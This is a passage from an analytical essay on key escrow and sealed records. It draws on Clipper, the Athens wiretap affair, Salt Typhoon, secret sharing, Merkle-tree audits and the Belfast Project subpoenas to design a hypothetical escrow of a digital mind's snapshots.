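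Most of the interviewees pointed to the fourth explanation, the software industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Microsoft and the encryption company RSA Data Security argued that nobody abroad would buy a product whose keys the US government could obtain. To win companies over, the administration proposed from July 1996 that private firms hold the keys instead of federal agencies. In October it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop key escrow, which officials now called key recovery. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to work on it, though it is unclear how many intended to finish. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Jarvis and Martin conclude that these refusals ended any hope of an international system, and that this ended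 the policy.

This explanation is probably right, but it rests on the memories of eleven people about 25 years later, and some of them had a reputation to defend. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and blamed the lawsuits and public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, thought that industry and the privacy campaigners had won together. He also said that nobody had looked closely at the industry's argument. A company could, for instance, have sold escrowed products in Turkey with the keys held there under Turkish court orders.

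If Clipper failed because foreigners distrusted American key holders, its failure is weaker evidence against Mara's deposit than it first appears. She and Ben choose their own custodians and don't have to sell anything abroad. She also has a reason to take part, because Ben won't pay her otherwise. Ordinary buyers of a Clipper telephone got nothing from the escrow feature, and criminals could buy a different telephone. The more serious warning for Mara is the engineers' argument that key escrow would have been dangerous even if people had wanted it.

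### Secret, universal and fast

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, made the fullest technical case against key escrow. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, updated their 1997 analysis. They examined what it would take to give governments access, leaving aside whether governments should have it. They did not object to small systems, such as the spare keys many companies already kept so that they could read their own files if an employee left or lost a password. The danger came mostly from three things that governments wanted and companies didn't: access without the owner's knowledge, a system that covered all encryption, and a response within two hours at any time of day or night.

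In 2014 and 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called again for guaranteed access to encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by most of the same experts with some new colleagues, concluded that the damage from such access would now be greater because so much more of life depended on encryption.

Mara's deposit largely avoids these three demands. Police want secrecy because a suspect who knows about a wiretap will stop talking. But a key's owner is the person most likely to notice a false request for it, so secrecy removes what the 1998 report calls the first line of defence. Ben loses very little by notifying Mara, because she can't change copies she has already sealed. The contract should require that she be told of every request and have time to answer before the arbiter rules.

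In 1998 the United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might have requested keys from a universal escrow system, and the key holders would have had to tell genuine requests from forged ones. A thief who stole one officer's electronic signature could have used it to request many people's keys. Mara's key holders need to recognise only one arbiter, whom they can meet in person. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues accepted that escrow works tolerably well on this scale. Many companies keep copies of the keys to their staff's laptops, so if the police suspect a trader at a London bank of fraud, they can serve a legal notice on the bank's chief executive. The advantage of small scale would disappear if sealed deposits became a normal condition of employment for digital minds and a few large custodians held millions of these deposits.

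Speed is the easiest of the three to give up. A two-hour deadline leaves no time to look into a suspicious request, and the keys must always be reachable over a network. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several people. By the time Ben complains, the plans have already leaked, so waiting a month for the snapshot to be opened does him little further harm. If he needs something urgent, such as a court order to stop the rival's sales, he will have to get it with other evidence. Mara's key holders could therefore keep their shares on cards in bank vaults in different cities. The officers who carried floppy disks by hand in 1994 are a better model for her than the automated network meant to replace them.

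### What a slow and open deposit doesn't fix

Insiders can still abuse their position, even if the system works slowly. The custodian also has to stay in business and maintain its standards for five years. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1998 that a key holder might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor while still able to decrypt everything. In Mara's case the competitor might be the rival, who could buy the custodian for less than the plans are worth. The next section covers how to choose custodians so that no single failure of this kind matters.

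Any escrow also gives up forward secrecy. Modern communication systems create a new key for each conversation and destroy it at the end, so a thief who breaks in next year can't read what people said this year. An escrow can't do this, because it has to keep keys in case someone needs them. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1998) treated this as a serious drawback. By 2015 it mattered more, because companies such as Twitter, Microsoft and Facebook were moving to messages that disappear.

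A mind that forgets has something like forward secrecy. If Mara deletes a client's secrets when a job is over, nobody who breaks into her later can find them. Her sealed snapshots remove this protection, because the copy from the first spring still contains everything she knew that spring. She and Ben could agree that the custodian destroys each copy after a year, except the one from signing day. The custodian would then hold at most six copies instead of twenty-one. Ben would lose some evidence about old leaks, and Mara's risk would not fall in proportion to the number of copies, since the newest copy remembers most of what the older ones do.

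A stolen key can also let someone forge messages, because many systems now use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove who sent it. For this reason, the 1998 paper sees no legitimate use for escrowing signing keys. A person who loses one can cancel it and get another. Mara should therefore keep her signing keys in separate hardware, outside the snapshot, and replace them after any opening. This will not stop a stolen copy from passing as her in conversation. The paper suggests that a supervisor who gets an unusual request by telephone could check the caller's identity by mentioning an experience they had shared, but a copy of Mara would remember that experience too.

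The greatest difference is that the owner of a leaked key can replace it and stop the damage from growing, but Mara can't replace her memories, her friend's diagnosis or her own character. The nearest ordinary comparison is the theft of US government personnel files reported in 2015. *Keys Under Doormats* predicted that this theft would give outsiders leverage over officials for years. A stolen mind would be worse, because the thief could also run it, and any threat or offer that works on the copy may work on the living Mara.

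The earlier sums treated a theft and a supervised opening as equally harmful, which understated the harm of escrow. Using the earlier figures, the deal is worth $8,000 to Mara and an opening costs her $100,000. If she is honest, openings and false findings cost her $2,040 on average, which leaves $5,960 to cover the 1% risk of theft. She should sign only if a theft would cost her less than $596,000, or about six times as much as an opening. Many people would put the theft of their whole mind well above that. If a theft would cost Mara $10 million, the chance of one over the five years would have to be below about one in 1,700 for her to sign.

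### The case for lawful access

Key escrow's supporters had an argument, although distinguished experts opposed them. Denning and Smid begin by saying that court-authorised wiretaps had been essential in preventing and solving serious crimes, including organised crime, corruption and terrorism, and that encryption nobody could open would put such evidence out of reach however good the reason for wanting it. Cameron made the same point in 2015, after the murders at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris. He said a country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even in extreme cases, with a warrant signed personally by a minister.

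Defenders of access can also say that the engineers showed that a way in for the police adds risk, but not whether the risk is worth taking. Jarvis and Martin point out that politicians had to make that decision, and governments accept other kinds of risk to catch murderers. The Clipper design also guarded against the risk with split keys, pairs of officers and audits. Baker thinks that people who defended privacy in the abstract are only beginning to see what criminals and terrorists can do with unbreakable encryption.

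Opponents reply that the predicted disaster never came. In 1992 the FBI warned that within three years at most 40% of its wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Blaze found that, by the official count for 2010, investigators had met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had learned to get the conversation from the computer or telephone at either end, where it isn't encrypted. These figures are good evidence against the forecasts of the 1990s but much weaker evidence about today, because they predate default encryption on phones and messaging services.

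The government still wanted access after key escrow was defeated. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a secret programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption products. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in such methods because it had lost the public argument. If so, the case for escrow looks somewhat better, since a published system with warrants and audits is easier to supervise than a secret one. According to the *New York Times*, the NSA had also planted a flaw in a widely used standard for generating random numbers, so Mara and Ben should each contribute randomness to the keys that seal her snapshots, as the two Clipper agents did.

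More recent proposals try to avoid a central store of keys. British officials have suggested that a messaging company could silently add a government user to an encrypted chat when the law required it. Others have proposed that phones compare people's pictures with a list of known images of child abuse and report any matches. Civil rights groups and technology companies had successfully resisted both ideas by the time Jarvis and Martin wrote. Jim Dempsey, who campaigned against Clipper, told them that inertia had favoured the government in the 1990s and now favoured industry. Another campaigner, Marc Rotenberg, called key escrow a battle that doesn't necessarily stay won.

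The best part of the defenders' argument also applies to Mara's arrangement. Like the police, Ben may have no other way to find out what happened, and he has to convince an independent person before anyone looks. He also has Mara's agreement, which the police never had from the people they tapped. But the argument for lawful access doesn't depend on agreement. Once a sealed copy of Mara exists, a prosecutor who suspects her of something unrelated to Ben can argue that no vault should be beyond a court's reach. The clause in her contract that limits openings to Ben's complaint binds only the people who signed it.

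## Whom to trust with the copy

The clause that limits openings to Ben's complaint works only if the people who hold Mara's file and its key obey it. They must keep the file for the life of the contract, open it when the arbiter rules that they should, and otherwise keep it closed, no matter who asks.

Who suffers depends on which duty the custodian neglects. If a disk fails and there is no spare, Ben loses his evidence, and so does Mara if she is innocent. If she is guilty, the loss helps her. If a thief copies the file, Mara is exposed, and so are Ben's plans, which are in it. If the custodian won't open the file when it should, Ben is no better off than if the file had been destroyed. If it opens the file for the wrong person, because of a bribe or a forged ruling, the harm is the same as from a theft. A custodian going bankrupt may fail in several of these ways at once, since it will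 probably dismiss its security staff while it is still charging customers.

The rival might bribe the custodian for a copy, a guilty Mara might bribe it to destroy the file, and Ben might bribe it for a look without a ruling. If the file is lost, the contract should count the loss against neither Mara nor Ben, because otherwise the one who benefited would have a reason to arrange it. The custodian should forfeit a bond that it posted at the start.

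The risk of a leak also grows with time. If a custodian has a 1% chance of leaking the file in any one year, the chance of a leak within *n* years is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 5% over Mara's five years, 10% over ten and 26% over thirty. The earlier sums used 1% for the whole contract, so they assumed a better custodian, with a yearly chance of about 0.2%. Mara's easiest protection is to have the file deleted as soon as the time for complaints runs out.

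### Custodians that failed

Many governments require telephone companies to be able to tap calls but let them do so only on a court's order, which makes these companies a good place to look for failures. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the worst known abuse of that power from testimony to the Greek parliament.

A lawful wiretap on Vodafone Greece's network needed two programs, both made by Ericsson. One ran in the switches, the computers that connect calls, and copied a conversation to a police line. Staff entered each court order in the other, so an auditor could compare the two and find any tap without an order. An upgrade in early 2003 had installed the first program, but Vodafone hadn't bought the second, so it could tap its customers but had no register of who was being tapped.

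In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders planted software in three phone switches, and they later added a fourth. The software operated the switches' copying function directly, which let the intruders tap about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and the defence and foreign ministers. It altered the command that listed running programs to leave itself out, and probably also the command that printed the checksums technicians use to spot tampering. Typing six spaces after an ordinary command turned off the log and the alarm meant to sound when logging stopped.

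Nobody noticed until January 24, 2005, when the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into it. The switches regularly saved copies of their own memory, and Ericsson found the tapped numbers and the rogue code in those copies. By going back through older copies, the investigators could work out who had called whom and when, though not what anyone had said. Ben hopes to get the same thing, on a small scale, from Mara's quarterly snapshots.

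Vodafone then ruined much of the remaining evidence. On March 8 its chief executive ordered the software removed, which almost certainly warned the intruders before the police could trace the phones receiving the calls. In July an upgrade wiped the access logs, and the company destroyed the visitors' books for the crucial weeks on its routine six-month schedule. The Greek privacy authority fined it €76 million. In 2015, ten years after the taps ended, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a man they believed was an American intelligence officer.

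Mara and Ben can base several contract terms on this. The custodian must not have the power to open a file without the means to record each opening, and the record must be on a separate machine, since the intruders had corrupted the switch's own checks. If the custodian discovers a break-in, it should keep every log, isolate the affected machines and call the police before doing anything the thief could notice.

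According to Abelson and colleagues, Telecom Italia's own employees appear to have enabled the tapping of 6,000 people in Italy between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and political leaders. The motive seems to have been money, possibly through blackmail. The NSA found security problems in every switch built for lawful wiretapping that was submitted to it, so the Greek switches were not unusually weak.

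The largest recent case is Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers whom US officials link to the Chinese state. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the hackers breached at least nine US providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted Donald Trump's phone during his presidential campaign. By September 2025 the FBI had counted victims in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

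Gallagher also describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, which concluded that US telephone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities". CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right. One of the weaknesses the report identified was an old signalling system called SS7, and two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers didn't get into the networks that way, though one official said they had used it for early reconnaissance. Still, a custodian has an obvious motive to withhold bad news about itself, so the contract should entitle Mara and Ben to see every security audit within, say, a month.

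The FBI has had trouble protecting its own records too. On February 17, 2026, it began investigating abnormal activity in a system that stores the numbers that suspects' phones call and the numbers that call them. *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (Nextgov, 2026) reported, citing sources, that the breach had exposed the numbers of people under surveillance. The first report, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026), said it was unclear whether Salt Typhoon was involved. The bureau later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (Bloomberg, 2026).

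A thief who had only those phone numbers could still learn whom the United States was watching. Similarly, a leak of a custodian's list of complaints could damage Mara even if none of her memories got out, because her other clients would learn that Ben had accused her of selling secrets.

The records most like Mara's snapshot are probably those of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. In 2020 an extortionist who had stolen its patient files demanded a ransom from the company, then wrote to the patients and threatened to publish what they had told their therapists. The company went bankrupt the following year. A thief with Mara's snapshot could blackmail Mara, her friend over the diagnosis, and her client over the merger.

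These cases don't give a yearly rate of failure, because well-kept archives don't get reported. They also come from systems that staff use every day over a network. A sealed snapshot can be kept on a disconnected disk, and in that respect Mara's custodian has an easier job than an AI company guarding its models' weights. The company must keep the weights ready to run on the machines that answer its customers, while the custodian doesn't need to decrypt the snapshot until the arbiter rules.

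Weights and snapshots are both large, so the keeper can protect them by limiting how fast data may leave the building. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to send out a two-terabyte file, and somebody ought to notice in that time. The limit doesn't protect the 256-bit key, which a thief could read out over the telephone.

### Splitting the key

Secret sharing lets Mara and Ben rely on several imperfect custodians for the key instead of one perfect one. Suppose the key is the number 7. Mara draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at a height of 7. She chooses the slope at random, say 4, so the line is 11 high one step along, 15 at two steps and 19 at three. Each of three holders gets one of those points. Any two of them can draw a line through their points and read off the 7.

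One holder alone can draw a line through her point to any height on the axis, so she can't tell which is the real key. With ordinary whole numbers she could still learn a little, such as whether the key is odd, so the real method uses remainders after division by a very large prime. To require three holders instead of two, Mara uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Suppose each holder, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of leaking its share during the contract and a 5% chance of losing it. The key leaks if the leaked shares are enough to rebuild it. It is lost if the shares the holders still have are not enough to rebuild it.

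| Arrangement | Chance the key leaks | Chance the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

If any two of three shares can open the copy, and each holder independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance that exactly two leak is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71%, and the chance that all three leak is 0.01%. The total, about 0.7%, is also the chance of losing the copy if each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing their share, because fewer than two shares would remain.

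Requiring both of two holders to rebuild the key, as the Clipper system did, makes a leak twenty times less likely than with one holder but nearly doubles the chance of losing the key. Mara might prefer 3 of 4 because she cares more about theft, but Ben would then be twelve times as likely to lose his evidence as with 3 of 5. When any *t* of *n* holders can rebuild the key, a thief has to corrupt *t* of them, and someone who wants to destroy the key has to corrupt *n* − *t* + 1. These numbers are equal when *n* = 2*t* − 1, as in 2 of 3, 3 of 5 and 4 of 7. Those are the natural choices unless Mara and Ben agree that one danger is worse.

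Whether 3 of 5 is good enough depends on what a theft would cost. If Mara would lose $10 million, the highest acceptable chance of theft over the five years, calculated earlier, is about one in 1,700. With 3 of 5, the key leaks about once in 860 contracts, which is too often. With 4 of 7, it leaks about once in 5,200. But a thief also needs the encrypted file, which a different firm can store. If that firm has a 5% chance of leaking the file, independent of the key holders, the chance of losing both with 3 of 5 is about one in 17,000.

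Storing the encrypted file in three places also makes sense. A thief then has more places to steal it from, but the file is useless without the key. If each place has an independent 5% chance of losing its copy, all three will lose theirs only about once in 8,000 contracts.

Mara can reduce the risk of a leak by replacing the shares every year, without changing the key. The holders draw a fresh curve through the same 7, each take a new point, and destroy the old ones. A share stolen in the first year then can't be combined with one stolen in the second. If each holder has a 5% chance of leaking over five years, or about 1% in each year, the chance that three of the five leak in the same year is about 0.005% over the contract, compared with 0.12% without replacement. Nobody can check that the holders destroy their old shares, but if at least three of the five do, too few remain to rebuild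 the key.

Splitting the key also makes bribery harder. Suppose one person in five would take the money, and everyone else would go to the police. A briber who needs only one holder succeeds 20% of the time, while one who must bribe three in a row succeeds less than 1% of the time. The contract could lower the briber's odds further by paying a reward to any holder who reports an offer.

### When the holders fail together

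All these figures assume that the holders fail independently, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose all five holders keep their shares on the same brand of device, and there is a 1% chance that somebody finds a flaw that opens every one. The chance of a leak with 3 of 5 rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Going to 4 of 7 hardly helps if the new holders use the same device, because the chance is still just over 1%.

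A weakness can lie in a supplier that none of the holders thinks of as a custodian. Abelson and colleagues mention that in 2011 thieves stole seed keys from the security company RSA. A seed key is a number from which a device generates other keys, and RSA's customers used such devices to log in to their own systems. A bank and a law firm with nothing else in common could both have relied on RSA's devices.

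A shared employer is a simpler problem. If five trustees work for one firm, their boss can order them all to hand over their shares, and the same personnel department may have hired them all carelessly. A shared government is harder to avoid, since one law or one determined minister can compel every holder in the country. Clipper's two escrow agents were in different departments, but both departments were part of the US executive branch.

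Spreading the holders across countries helps with this, though Abelson and colleagues doubt that it can work for everybody's keys. They ask whether the United States and China could find one escrow agent acceptable to both, and whether one government alone could then obtain a key. Mara and Ben don't need to satisfy governments, so they could choose holders in five countries and accept that opening the copy will take longer.

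The holders also all rely on the same documents. A forged ruling good enough to fool one careful holder may fool all five, and then splitting the key will not have helped. Each holder should therefore confirm the ruling with the arbiter directly, using a telephone number or signing key obtained on the day the contract was signed, not one printed on the ruling.

How Mara and Ben choose the holders matters as much as how many there are. Each could name two, and those four could agree on a fifth. If any three of the five can open the file, neither pair can open it or block an opening on its own. The fifth holder has the deciding vote if the others side with whoever named them, so that person needs the most careful vetting.

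*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a more elaborate division of power for police access to locked phones. The custodians would be courts, government agencies, civil rights watchdogs and universities, and the police would need approval from a group of them. The design tolerates custodians who secretly help the police, provided that at least one is honest. The custodians can't open a phone themselves. Each phone has secretly chosen a number of other phones at random as its "access delegates", and the custodians' approval lets the police learn which phones those are. Officers must then find enough of them in person and collect an electronic signature from each.

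Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler made the process tedious on purpose. They want each opening to take as much work as the last, so that nobody can open phones by the thousand, and they want strangers to know that it is happening. This would be excessive for one contract between Mara and Ben. It would make more sense if a few large custodians held millions of snapshots, because a corrupt official couldn't open them all in an afternoon. The scheme needs phones with secure chips, makers who don't sabotage them, and a country whose institutions have some independence. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler don't want laws that require such access, and they published the design partly to show that governments asking for it don't need sole control.

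### Checking that the file still exists

Ben has the fingerprint of the encrypted file and wants to know that the custodian still has the file itself. Asking the custodian to send him the fingerprint every month wouldn't tell him much, because the custodian could have deleted the two-terabyte file to save on storage costs and kept only the 64-character fingerprint.

Ben needs a question that the custodian can answer only with the file. Before the deposit he could take a random number, attach it to the encrypted file and record the fingerprint of the two together. Later he sends the custodian the number, and only someone who has the whole file can work out the matching fingerprint. Each number works only once, because the custodian could store the answer. Weekly checks for five years take 260 numbers and 260 answers, about 17 kilobytes in all.

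That method makes the custodian read the entire file every week, and Ben can run out of questions. A better one divides the file into blocks, perhaps two million of a megabyte each, and takes the fingerprint of each. A computer then joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. Cryptographers call the resulting structure a Merkle tree. Ben keeps only the final fingerprint. When he asks for a block, the custodian sends it with the 21 other fingerprints he needs to recompute the final one, and he checks whether the result matches his.

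Ben needn't ask for many blocks. If the custodian has lost 1% of them, 460 random requests will hit at least one missing block 99% of the time, since 0.99^460 is about 0.01. A single lost block out of two million would nearly always go unnoticed. To protect against such small losses, Mara can add redundant data to the file before the deposit, so that anyone could rebuild it from, say, any 98% of the blocks. Ben's checks would then almost certainly catch any loss too large to repair. This combination of random checks and redundant data is called a proof of retrievability.

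The custodian can post such proofs in public, because strangers can't learn anything from blocks of an encrypted file. Key holders need a similar check, since an intact file is useless if three of the five have lost their shares. When they replace their shares each year, they will find out who still has one, and the remaining holders can bring in a substitute while enough of them remain to do it.

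AI companies could use the same method for retired models. Outsiders currently have to take Anthropic's word that it is keeping its old models' weights. Regular proofs would let anyone check that the company still held the file it had registered. Somebody with inside access would first have to confirm that the registered file was the model, because the proofs would work equally well for a file of zeros.

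Even with these proofs, Mara can't check that the custodian has deleted every copy. This is the strongest reason to split the key. When the contract ends, the holders destroy their shares, and if at least three of the five do so, any forgotten copies of the encrypted file are unreadable.

### A public record of every opening

The Athens intruders relied on leaving no record, so an escrow should open only if the opening is recorded. *SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) describes an anonymous browsing network designed on this principle. The network resembles Tor, which hides who is visiting a website by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. But it also stores each user's identity, encrypted so that only a consortium of independent bodies acting together can unlock it.

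If the police see suspicious traffic leaving the network, they send the consortium a request with reasons. The consortium records the request and its decision in a shared ledger that nobody can alter without being noticed. The computer holding the encrypted identity releases it only after receiving proof that the ledger contains an approved request. The consortium then decrypts the identity for the police. The public sees a general overview of requests as they happen and the full details after a delay, so that suspects aren't warned. Wagner and colleagues hope that people will notice patterns of abuse and leave the network if a government overreaches.

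For Mara's escrow, the arbiter would publish each ruling to a log, and no key holder would release a share until the ruling had been there for two weeks. Each entry would include the fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry would change all the later ones. Several people would have to keep copies and compare them, because otherwise whoever runs the log could show Mara one version and the key holders another.

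A log would also help people choose a custodian. Under the earlier figures, one depositor in twenty breaks a promise, and half of those breaches lead to an opening. So do 2% of the contracts that people keep, which makes about 44 openings per thousand deposits. A custodian that opened 200 per thousand, or none in ten years, would need to explain why.

The log's entries shouldn't name anyone, because a list of accused depositors, like the phone numbers in the FBI's system, would do harm by itself. The log could publish the date, the type of complaint and a fingerprint of the full ruling. Mara or Ben could reveal the ruling later if the arbiter misrepresented it. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler describe work by Frankle and colleagues that goes further by combining a tamper-proof ledger with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without disclosing anything else. This lets the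 public audit secret legal procedures while the investigations stay secret.

A log records only the openings that go through the proper procedure. If three of the five holders privately combine their shares, the log won't show it. Wagner and colleagues accept the same limit and assume that the consortium as a whole is honest, even if each user distrusts some of its members. Mara is safe from a secret opening as long as three of her holders insist on seeing the ruling in the log, because the other two can't rebuild the key.

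### Answering one question without opening the file

Even a proper opening is dangerous, because for a while the rebuilt key and the decrypted mind are in one place. Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which reads everything and then forgets it, would limit what information gets out, but someone could still steal the file from the machine the inspector runs on. A cryptographic method called multi-party computation avoids assembling the file at all. Several computers work out an answer together, and each sees only pieces that are meaningless on their own.

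Adding is the easiest case. Suppose Mara's accounts show payments of 30 and 12 from the rival, and the arbiter needs only the total. Her computer splits the 30 into 11, 4 and 15 and the 12 into 20, −13 and 5, then gives each of three holders one piece of each number. Each holder adds their two pieces, and the results are 31, −9 and 20, which add up to 42. If the holders announce only those three sums, everybody learns the total but not the separate payments. Multiplying and comparing take more work, because the holders have to exchange messages at almost every step.

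According to Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, Kroll and colleagues proposed using this method to carry out court-ordered requests for data in a way that is private but open to audit. It would suit a narrow question about Mara's notes, such as whether the odd price that appears only in her version of Ben's plans also appears in anything she sent out. Searching text for a number takes little computation, but running her mind would take a huge amount. Even a present-day language model may need hundreds of billions of multiplications for each word, and the holders would have to exchange messages throughout, so questioning her copy this way would be extremely slow. Unless Mara splits the data into pieces when she deposits it, the holders must also decrypt it jointly first, which adds to the work.

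The arbiter could instead open a small part of the file and leave the rest shut. If Mara's deposit contains 1,024 notebooks, the arbiter can open the one about Ben and use ten neighbouring fingerprints from the tree to confirm that it belongs to the original deposit. Each notebook needs its own key. It also needs its own random number, added before fingerprinting, because some notes are short enough to guess.

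Arms control poses a similar problem. A full list of a country's weapons sites would let inspectors check a disarmament treaty, but it is also a list of targets, so a government won't want to hand it over on the first day of talks. It could instead hand over the top fingerprint of the complete list, then open the entries a few at a time as the other side kept its part of the bargain. Because of the fingerprint, it couldn't rewrite the unopened entries in the meantime. If inspectors spotted a suspicious site in satellite pictures, they could ask the government to open the entry for it. If there was no such entry, they would have caught the government leaving something out.

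In this scheme the government keeps its own list, so it can refuse to open the next entry if it regrets the deal, and the other side learns only that it has refused. Mara's key holders can open the next notebook without her. That makes the evidence more dependable for Ben, but Mara can't stop the process when she thinks it has gone far enough, so the contract must set the order of opening. It might let the arbiter open her notebook about Ben, then her letters to the rival, and require a new ruling for anything else. Her friend's notebook would stay shut, but the arbiter would still learn of the friend's illness if Mara had written about it in the one about Ben.

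## How sealed records come to be opened for other purposes

Splitting Mara's key stops any one holder from opening her file, but honest holders will open it together if judges order them to. Suppose that in the fourth year, detectives investigating a murder learn that their suspect was one of Mara's clients. Ben hasn't complained, and her contract gives the police no right to the file. A prosecutor gets court orders anyway, three holders comply, and the detectives read what Mara knew that spring.

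This is mission creep, the use of a record for a purpose other than the one it was created for. It differs from theft, in which someone takes the file without authority, as the Athens intruders took telephone calls, and from a breach of the custodian's rules, such as selling the rival access. In mission creep everyone may be acting lawfully, so precautions against thieves and crooked custodians do little. The public log shows a proper order, and the custodian forfeits no bond. Vetting the holders carefully may even make matters worse for Mara, because scrupulous holders will obey a court order to open the record.

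Legal scholars usually call this function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) notes that hundreds of publications a year use the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change is large but hard to notice as it happens, which gives people grounds to dispute it.

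A court order in a murder case is too conspicuous to fit that definition well. A better example would be a custodian that starts training its lie detectors on opened copies, keeps the results longer because they are useful, and then sells the improved detectors to insurers. Each step is convenient, and nobody ever decides that disputes between clients should supply material for insurance checks. Mara loses her privacy either way, so the wider sense of the term, which includes sudden changes, suits her case better.

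An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, objects that definitions like Koops's treat function creep as an exception. It argues that people build data systems so that they can add functions later, and that such systems are normally repurposed. That seems too strong for a sealed packet in a Paris archive, whose contents answer one question about one discovery, but it is close to the truth for a snapshot, because an examiner could use the same file to investigate almost any question about Mara's life.

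The purpose can also stay the same while the protections weaken. The law scholar Naarttijärvi calls this a safeguard rollback. Officials accept strict limits on a new surveillance power, then argue that the limits make it ineffective. In Mara's case, arbiters might stop requiring outside evidence of a leak because the requirement blocks too many complaints. The snapshots would still be used only to settle disputes about promises, but many more innocent people would have their snapshots opened.

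### The Belfast Project

The closest precedent is an archive of confessions. In 2001 Boston College, a university in Massachusetts, began recording the memories of people who had fought in the Troubles, the three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. The journalist Ed Moloney proposed and directed the project. Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed republicans, and other interviewees came from Protestant paramilitary groups.

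The organisers gave each interviewee a code letter, and only Moloney and the librarian could consult the list of names. They had planned to keep copies in Belfast too, but decided that only the United States was safe. Each interviewee signed an agreement that restricted access until their death and left them "the ultimate power of release" until then.

That promise was more than the college could guarantee. The librarian had warned Moloney before the project started that the college might not be able to defy a court order. Moloney's contract therefore required a guarantee only "to the extent American law allows", but the forms the interviewees signed lacked those words. A treaty under which the United States and Britain help each other gather criminal evidence had been in force since December 1996, so the promise was vulnerable from the first interview.

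The agreements allowed interviews to be published after the interviewee's death, and in 2010 Moloney published a book based on those of two men who had died. The librarian and a colleague wrote its introduction. News outlets then reported that Dolours Price, who was still alive, had told researchers at a Boston-area university about her part in several IRA killings. One victim was Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA abducted and murdered in 1972. Her body stayed hidden for thirty years.

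The British authorities asked for help under the treaty, and in May 2011 a US commissioner sent the college subpoenas for the interviews with Price and Brendan Hughes. The college handed over the Hughes recordings, because his death had ended the restriction on them, but resisted the rest. In August it received a second subpoena, for everything about McConville in the other interviews.

Moloney and McIntyre went to court themselves to block the subpoenas and lost. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (2012) that the treaty gave private people no right to obstruct a request, and that a promise of confidentiality was no legal reason to withhold evidence from a criminal investigation. The judges relied on a 1972 Supreme Court decision against reporters who wanted to protect their sources, and said the situation was "clearly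 avoidable". One of the three judges agreed only reluctantly, because he thought the Constitution gave researchers some protection, though not enough to win this case.

The college's own appeal went better. A district judge had read more than 170 interviews in private and ordered the release of 85, often a person's entire series because one or two recordings mentioned McConville. Torruella (2013), writing for the appeals court in *In re Request from the United Kingdom*, cut the 85 to eleven. Only two of the 42 interviews recorded by an interviewee with the code letter Z were relevant. The government had argued that judges had no power to review relevance under the treaty. Torruella answered that this would reduce courts to rubber stamps, but he also refused the college's request for a stricter test of relevance than in other criminal investigations.

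That kind of narrowing could help Mara only if her file can be opened in parts. Her notebooks have separate keys, so a judge could order one opened and leave the rest sealed. But her memories of a client, her friend and Ben may all be stored in the same weights, in which case an order to open any of them would open the others too.

### What became of the evidence

Prosecutors charged Ivor Bell with soliciting McConville's murder, based on Z's two interviews. The code letter did little to hide Z's identity, because he called himself "Ivor" several times, mentioned a brother named Billy, and described an arrest and a prison term that matched Bell's. By the 2019 hearing, Bell was 82 and unfit to stand trial because of dementia, so the jury had only to decide whether he had done what the prosecution alleged.

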